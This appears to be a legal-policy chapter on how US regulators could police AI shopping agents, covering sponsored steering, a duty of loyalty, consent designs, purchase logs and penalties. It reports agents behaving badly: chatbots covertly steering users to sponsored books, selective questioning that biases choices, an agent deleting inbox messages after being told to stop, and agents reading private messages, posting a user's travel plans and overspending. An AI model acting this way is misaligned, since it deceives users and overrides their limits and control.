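Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how easily a chatbot can steer people. They asked 2,012 readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which they had randomly picked a fifth of the titles to be sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

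The same experiment suggests that unfairness would be a poor theory for these cases. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Most of those who had kept their book did not change their minds even after learning about the sponsorship. It would be hard to show that they suffered a substantial injury. Deception fits better, because a person who thinks an agent is working only for them would want to know that a seller is paying its maker.

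Proving the steering could be difficult too. An assistant can influence a choice just by deciding what to ask, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explains with a computer simulation. If a partner's headphones have the longest battery life, the assistant can ask Nora about battery life, never mention comfort, and still rank the products honestly according to her answers.

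*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of twelve AI models, reports that a user prompt of thirty tokens, about two dozen words, defeated sponsored recommendations. A maker could argue from this that users can easily avoid steering. But users need a reason to type such a prompt, and in the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias.

### A duty of loyalty

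Several scholars would address steering by applying a rule from the law on human agents, who must act for the benefit of the person they represent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this duty of loyalty as a response to the concern that agents will exploit their position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that loyalty requires more than helpfulness, since an agent can complete a task and still have a conflict of interest. The paper mentions Daydream, a shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales, and suggests that Amazon may have to show that its shopping assistant Rufus does not favour Amazon's own goods.

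*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares agents to doctors, who owe their patients loyalty because patients lack the expertise to check the advice. The comparison is reasonable when a shopper never sees the products an agent rejected. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* likewise calls for agents to put users' interests ahead of those of the companies they deal with.

A duty of loyalty could go too far. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), all the benefits of an agent's actions should go to the user unless the law forbids it, and a developer's restrictions on harmful behaviour can conflict with this. Taken literally, this principle would make it disloyal for an agent to refuse a lawful but cruel request. A duty limited to financial conflicts of interest, such as payments from sellers, would deal with the consumer problem and leave developers free to set safety rules.

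Busch supports something like the narrower version, combining "loyalty by design" with disclosure of commercial relationships. Model rules from the European Law Institute also require an agent's provider to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The book experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone would be enough. In the United States, the FTC could already enforce a limited form of loyalty against any company that advertises its agent as working only for the user.

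### Harm without a payment

Some of the worst things an agent can do cost the user no money at the time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox, even after she told it to stop. The unrequested actions in Yan's own experiment included reading private messages and publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

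The charge-based theories do not apply to these actions. Unfairness might, but it usually requires more than distress. Lost work files could qualify if people spent money or many hours replacing them. An embarrassing public post probably would not, unless it led to something worse, such as a burglary while the user was away. The FTC did treat misuse of private data as an injury in the Alexa and Ring complaints, but no court ruled on whether it was one.

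Deception is again the more useful theory. A maker that offers a "confirm before acting" setting has promised that the agent will ask first, and the FTC could enforce that promise even if the agent spent no money.

An agent may also disclose information that sellers later use to raise prices. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set the price each customer sees. If Nora's agent told a shop that she would pay up to $150, the shop could raise a $120 price to $149, and she would have authorised the full charge.

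### The case for restraint

Critics of broad enforcement have a serious argument about unfairness in particular. The test does not require intent, so a regulator could treat almost any common software error as a violation. Makers might respond by asking users to approve every action, but Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions even when they had to decide on each one. Large companies could also bear the legal risk more easily than small ones. Busch warns that uniform rules could burden independent shopping agents unnecessarily while being too lenient towards agents built into a phone's operating system.

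New rules may also be less necessary than they seem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists manipulative web design among the problems that seem at first to require radically rethinking the law. Two of the five theories already fit agents well, at least where a maker has broken a promise or ignored a clear limit.

The technology is also changing quickly, so a detailed rule based on 2025 results might already be out of date. Cuvin and colleagues found that year that more capable models were easier to manipulate, but Li and colleagues found the reverse a year later. On their general retail site with all the sales techniques switched on, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs with little reasoning and 90% with more. But GPT-5.6-Sol still failed in all 50 runs, even with more reasoning, when Li and colleagues increased the number of products to 2,112,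 because it never looked past the first page of results.

Busch takes these concerns seriously but thinks waiting is now the greater risk, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become dominant. (CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though Busch alone is responsible for its content.) Busch recommends starting with guidance on existing law and filling the most serious gaps, then writing rules for technical protocols once it is clear which ones the market will use.

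That order would also suit the FTC. It could start with a maker whose agent repeatedly ignored spending limits, because such a case would need no new law and the receipts would provide the evidence. Cases about vague requests could wait until there is better evidence of what people expect when they make them.

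## Which remedies carry over to agents

If the FTC won a case against a maker whose agent ignored spending limits, it would still need a remedy that repaid customers and prevented further overcharges. The earlier cases offer seven remedies. The FTC obtained most of them through settlements and can obtain any of them that way, but it needs a legal basis to impose one on a company that refuses to settle.

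| Remedy | What it would require of an agent's maker | Legal basis if the maker does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Repay charges that exceeded the user's instructions | Section 19, through a broken rule or statute, or an administrative order plus proof of dishonesty or fraud |
| Consent before charges | Build limits and confirmations into the agent | An administrative order, or a court injunction if violations are likely to recur; ROSCA for subscriptions |
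| Data and model deletion | Delete data it should not have kept, and models built from it | COPPA for children's data; otherwise an order under Section 5 |
| Limits on staff access | Restrict and record who reads users' conversations | An order under Section 5 |
| Civil penalties | Pay the US Treasury | A knowing breach of a rule or a statute such as ROSCA or COPPA, or breach of an earlier order |
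| Notices | Tell affected users what happened and what they can claim | Part of an order |
| Compliance reporting | Keep records and send the FTC sworn reports | Part of an order |

### Refunds when the shop has the money

Apple could refund children's purchases because it had collected the money. Nora's $385 went to the shop, and the maker of her agent may have earned only a monthly fee. A refund order would make the maker pay money it never received, so requiring it to cover only the loss the agent caused would be fairer. If Nora returned the headphones, for example, the maker could pay the postage and anything the shop refused to refund.

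Nora's loss would at least be easy to calculate. In the 2016 case, Judge Coughenour considered the FTC's estimate of $26.5 million too high, partly because it might have counted failed password attempts unrelated to children's unauthorised purchases, according to Fortune (2016). The FTC also proposed a minimum of $12.2 million, with any shortfall going to the government. Amazon wanted to exclude purchases made at certain times of day and later purchases by customers who had already received one refund (Consumerist, *Amazon Must Issue Refunds, Not Gift Cards, To Parents Unfairly Billed*, 2016). An agent's maker could avoid most of this argument by comparing each user's stated limit with the total the agent paid.

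With such a list, the maker could pay customers automatically, as Amazon had to do for some Prime members. Making customers ask for refunds is less reliable. Coughenour noted that 1,573 customers had asked Amazon to refund in-app purchases and received nothing (Carrier Management, 2016).

The Prime settlement has two other features worth copying. An independent supervisor checks the payments and the rejected claims, and reports to the court every three months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon also pays for the supervisor and the administration separately, so these costs do not reduce the refunds. An agent's maker should also have to give refunds in money. Coughenour refused to let Amazon use gift cards because it would "undoubtedly recapture some of the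 profits", and an agent's maker would do the same if it offered a credit towards next month's subscription.

### Four designs for consent

An order requiring express informed consent would leave the maker to choose a design. The table applies four possible designs to Nora's order.

| Design | Would it have stopped the $385 order? | What it misses | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of every purchase | Yes, if Nora read the total | Purchases people approve without thinking | One interruption per purchase |
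| Spending cap | Yes | Wrong products that cost less than the cap | None until an order exceeds the cap |
| List of permitted shops | No, because she already used this shop | Bad purchases from shops on the list | The agent cannot use cheaper shops elsewhere |
| Cancellation window | Only if she saw the notice in time | Orders nobody checks | A delay before each order |

Requiring users to confirm every purchase may still let many unwanted ones through. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those that went beyond the task. Someone who answered prompts every day for a year might well be less attentive than these participants, who answered 18, though Yan did not test this. The CMA also warns that people who delegate a lot may become less able to notice an agent's errors.

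Suppose a household's agent makes 100 purchases a year. It exceeds the stated limit three times and buys the wrong thing within the limit five times. If the household catches mistakes at the rate in Yan's experiment, 59.6%, confirming everything would stop about five of the eight mistakes at the cost of 100 prompts. A cap that simply refuses any order above the limit would stop three, with no prompts at all. The cap catches fewer mistakes, but probably the more expensive ones. (The numbers of purchases and mistakes are invented, and people may respond differently when the money is their own.)

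The best design would probably combine a cap with a few confirmations. The agent would ask before exceeding the cap, using a new shop or starting a subscription, and would otherwise buy without interrupting the user. In an illustrative case study of a shopping agent, the CMA similarly suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions.

The cap should count the first year of charges for any subscription, because counting only the first payment would miss the renewals. It should apply to total spending over a period as well as to single orders. Otherwise, an agent could stay under it by splitting a large purchase, much as children could buy several $19.99 items on Amazon without a password.

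A cancellation window is a useful addition to these checks but a poor substitute for them. The 2014 settlements require an act that authorises the charge, and failing to cancel is not an act. Holding an order for two hours would also be a nuisance for someone trying to buy concert tickets.

The FTC's privacy orders help define a valid confirmation. The Ring order rules out manipulative consent screens, so a maker could not rely on a large "Approve all" button beside a tiny "Review". The Alexa order requires disclosures in a purely spoken exchange to be spoken too. By that standard, a voice agent would have to say "$385, then $15 a month for the app" before asking the user to confirm, rather than leave the price to a phone notification.

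### Deleting an agent's memory

An order like the one in the Alexa case would require the maker of an agent to delete conversations when users ask, and to stop using them to improve its products. But an agent also draws conclusions from those conversations, and after a few months it may have recorded that a user is short of money, has a ten-year-old son and buys whatever is on sale.

The Alexa order lets Amazon keep using any "data product" it created before a deletion, and the version that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington entered counts data produced by inference or prediction as a data product. Read literally, the same terms would let a company delete Nora's messages but keep the conclusion that she is short of money. That mattered less for a speaker used mostly to set timers. An order against an agent's maker should treat anything inferred about an identifiable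 user as part of that user's data.

Deleting models is harder because many agents run on a general model from another company, and destroying that model over one shopping service's data would be disproportionate. The FTC could more realistically order the agent's maker to delete the parts it built itself from users' conversations, such as a system that ranks products. The maker could still invoke an exception like Ring's for technically infeasible deletions. The order could make that exception harder to use by requiring the maker to record, from then on, which data it uses to train each model.

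### Staff who read conversations

Ring's limits on staff access would need few changes to work for agents. The court order requires Ring to limit access to what each job needs and to check every year that employees still need it (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). An agent's transcripts and screenshots can be as sensitive as video from a bedroom, because they can show bank balances, medical orders and private messages.

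A maker could still help Nora under these rules. Under Ring's order, a recording does not count as private if the customer expressly agrees to submit it for customer service. Nora could likewise send the maker the part of her conversation about the headphones without giving its employees access to the rest of her history.

The FTC would have to show either that careless access was unfair, which Ring's settlement did not resolve, or that the maker had misled users about it.

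### Keeping a purchase log after a deletion request

Nora needs a record of her instruction to show she set a $150 limit, and the maker needs the same record to defend itself against customers who change their minds. But Nora may ask the maker to delete her data, perhaps before she notices the charge.

The Alexa order does little to resolve this conflict. Amazon must delete a user's recordings and full transcripts on request, even those that led to a purchase. Amazon keeps a record of the actions Alexa took, but in a dispute like Nora's this would show only that the agent bought $380 headphones, not that she had asked for something cheaper. EU data protection law is more flexible because it lets a company refuse to delete data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim.

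The following proposal is analysis, not a statement of what any law requires. The maker should keep a separate log for each purchase, containing:

- the user's exact instruction, as text, with the date and time;
- the limits the agent derived from it, such as "$150 including delivery";
- the seller, the product, the total and any renewal terms on the final checkout page;
- any confirmation the agent requested, and the answer;
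- the version of the agent and of the model it used;
- any later change, cancellation or refund.

The log should leave out the rest of the conversation, the full card number, and any pages the agent visited but did not buy from. It should include a recording of the instruction only if the user chooses to keep one, for example to show whether a parent or a child was speaking.

Nora should be able to read and download the whole log. The maker's support staff should see it only when she disputes a purchase, and the maker should record each time they open it. The bank and the shop should receive only the entry for the disputed order. Regulators and courts could demand logs under their usual powers, but nobody should use the logs for advertising or to train models.

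A recent case against Amazon shows why access to records needs firm rules. US law entitles victims of identity theft to a company's records of transactions made in their name, free of charge and within 30 days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), filed in June, the government alleged that Amazon failed to provide these records, and Amazon agreed to pay $2.25 million without admitting or denying the allegation. The proposed order lets Amazon refuse a request if it is not confident of the requester's identity. An agent's maker needs a similar check, since a thief or a suspicious ex-husband could use a purchase log.

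Nora could not use that law, because nobody stole her identity. Even if a thief had hijacked someone's agent, the victim might not get a full account of what happened, because the proposed order exempts "Internet navigational data", which could include the pages the agent visited before it paid.

The maker should keep the full log only as long as a dispute might require it. A debit card customer normally has 60 days from the bank statement to report an unauthorised charge, and the bank then needs time to investigate. Keeping the log for six months, or for six months after the last payment on a subscription, would usually cover both. The maker could then delete Nora's words and keep only the date, the limit, the total and whether she confirmed it. It could keep these for three years, the normal time limit for the FTC to seek refunds over a broken rule. If a dispute was open, it would keep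 the full log until the dispute ended.

If Nora asked for deletion earlier, the maker should delete everything else at once and tell her what remains and on what date it will delete the log. Under a stricter version, the maker would give Nora a copy of the log and keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. If anyone altered the copy, its code would no longer match. This would protect her privacy better, but the maker would have little to defend itself with if she lost the copy or refused to produce it.

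### Notices and reports

Amazon must send notices by email and post to Prime members who can claim a refund, and it had to link to the settlement from its home page for 30 days. An agent's users may never visit the maker's website, and some let an agent sort their email. The maker should therefore deliver the notice through the agent itself, aloud if it is a voice agent, and the agent should not be able to dismiss the notice for the user.

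The Prime order also requires Amazon to keep complaints, refund requests and a digital copy of every screen customers see when they join or cancel. Copies of screens would not be enough for an agent, because two people who type the same request may get different results. The agent's maker should also run the same test purchases on every new version and record how often the agent breaks a limit. The FTC could check the results itself, since the Prime order allows its staff to pose as customers without warning Amazon.

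The Alexa order also requires Amazon to write down which reasonable safeguards it knows about but has not adopted, and why, though only for location data. A similar requirement would be useful for agents, because the maker of Nora's agent would have to explain in writing why the agent did not compare the checkout total with her limit.

### Penalties beside revenue

The table compares four of the sums with the number of people affected and with Amazon's revenue. All the revenue comparisons use the $380 billion a year given in the 2023 Alexa complaint. Amazon has grown since, so the times shown for it to earn the sums in the later cases are too long.

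| Case | Sum | People affected | Sum per person | Time for Amazon to take in as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, 2023 | $25 million | More than 800,000 children with profiles | At most $31 | 35 minutes |
| Ring, 2023 | $5.8 million | 117,044 customers who were sent payments | About $50 | 8 minutes |
| Prime, 2025 | $2.5 billion | An estimated 35 million | About $71 | 2.4 days |
| Identity theft records, 2026 (proposed) | $2.25 million | Unknown | Unknown | 3 minutes |

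Revenue shows how easily a company can pay, but deterrence depends more on what it gained. If a practice earns a company *G* and the chance of a penalty is *p*, a penalty of *F* removes the expected profit only when

*p* × *F* > *G*

For example, if a maker earns $20 million by leaving out a confirmation step and has a one in four chance of being penalized, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make the omission unprofitable on average.

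Even the Prime settlement may not pass this test. If the 35 million people had paid $14.99 a month for an average of six months, their fees would have totaled about $3.1 billion, more than Amazon agreed to pay. The true average could be much lower, and some of these people wanted Prime, but the settlement does not look excessive.

The $1 billion civil penalty, about $29 per person, was far below the legal maximum. At $50,120 per violation, 35 million violations would have allowed a penalty of about $1.75 trillion, which no court would impose. Amazon had argued that it owed no penalty because it did not know it was breaking ROSCA. Judge Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2024), and the settlement left Amazon's argument undecided.

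*F* may be zero for an agent that overspends on a single purchase, because ROSCA does not apply and a first breach of Section 5 alone usually brings no penalty. Britain's rules are much tougher, at least for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. For a company with revenue of $380 billion, that would be $38 billion, about 15 times the Prime settlement, and the company might also have to compensate consumers.

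### What the companies did afterwards

The Associated Press (2016) reported that by November 2016, Apple, Google and Amazon all required a password for in-app purchases or asked customers to opt in to buying without one. This is good evidence that the cases changed how app stores work. Amazon made the change without an order about its future conduct, though the FTC was already investigating the company.

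The effect on Amazon's other products seems to have been weaker. A court found in 2016 that Amazon had charged people without their consent, yet the Prime settlement covers people who signed up through disputed designs from June 2019 onwards. The identity theft case concerns requests Amazon received from April 2024, less than a year after it accepted the Alexa order. None of these later cases accused Amazon of breaking an earlier order, and a company with so many products will face more complaints than most. But each order covered only one product or practice, so Amazon could obey all of them and still repeat a mistake elsewhere.

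An order about agents should cover all of a company's software that can spend a customer's money. If it named only Alexa+, Amazon could make the same mistake with its shopping assistant, Rufus.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the companies comply. Amazon's first sworn report on Prime was due to the FTC in September 2026, but the order does not require Amazon to publish it. The refund supervisor's reports go to the court, so the public may learn more about the payments than about whether Prime is now easy to cancel.

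### Why an early fix can prevent an injunction

Coughenour refused to issue an injunction against Amazon because Section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, not one that has stopped and is unlikely to start again. He contrasted Amazon with companies that had "engaged in continuous, fraudulent practices", according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Ruling in FTC v. Amazon Carries Implications for Data Security* (2016).

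The law firm predicted that companies would gain bargaining power in data breach cases, because they usually improve their security before the FTC sues. Ring's settlement suggests that this advantage is limited. Ring had restricted most staff access by February 2019, four years before the FTC sued, and still accepted 20 years of supervision. According to the order, the settlement spared the FTC from bringing an administrative case and then suing for money. In an administrative case the FTC can also act against a company that "has been" breaking the law, so a company can still face action after fixing a fault.

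The maker of an agent could argue, as Amazon did, that it has already fixed the problem, in this case by replacing the model that overspent. That should persuade a judge less than Amazon's new prompts did. A password prompt works the same way until somebody redesigns it, but a new model may misread "From $129" even if the last one had learned not to. The maker would have a much better case if it had added ordinary code that blocks any payment above the user's limit, whichever model is in use.
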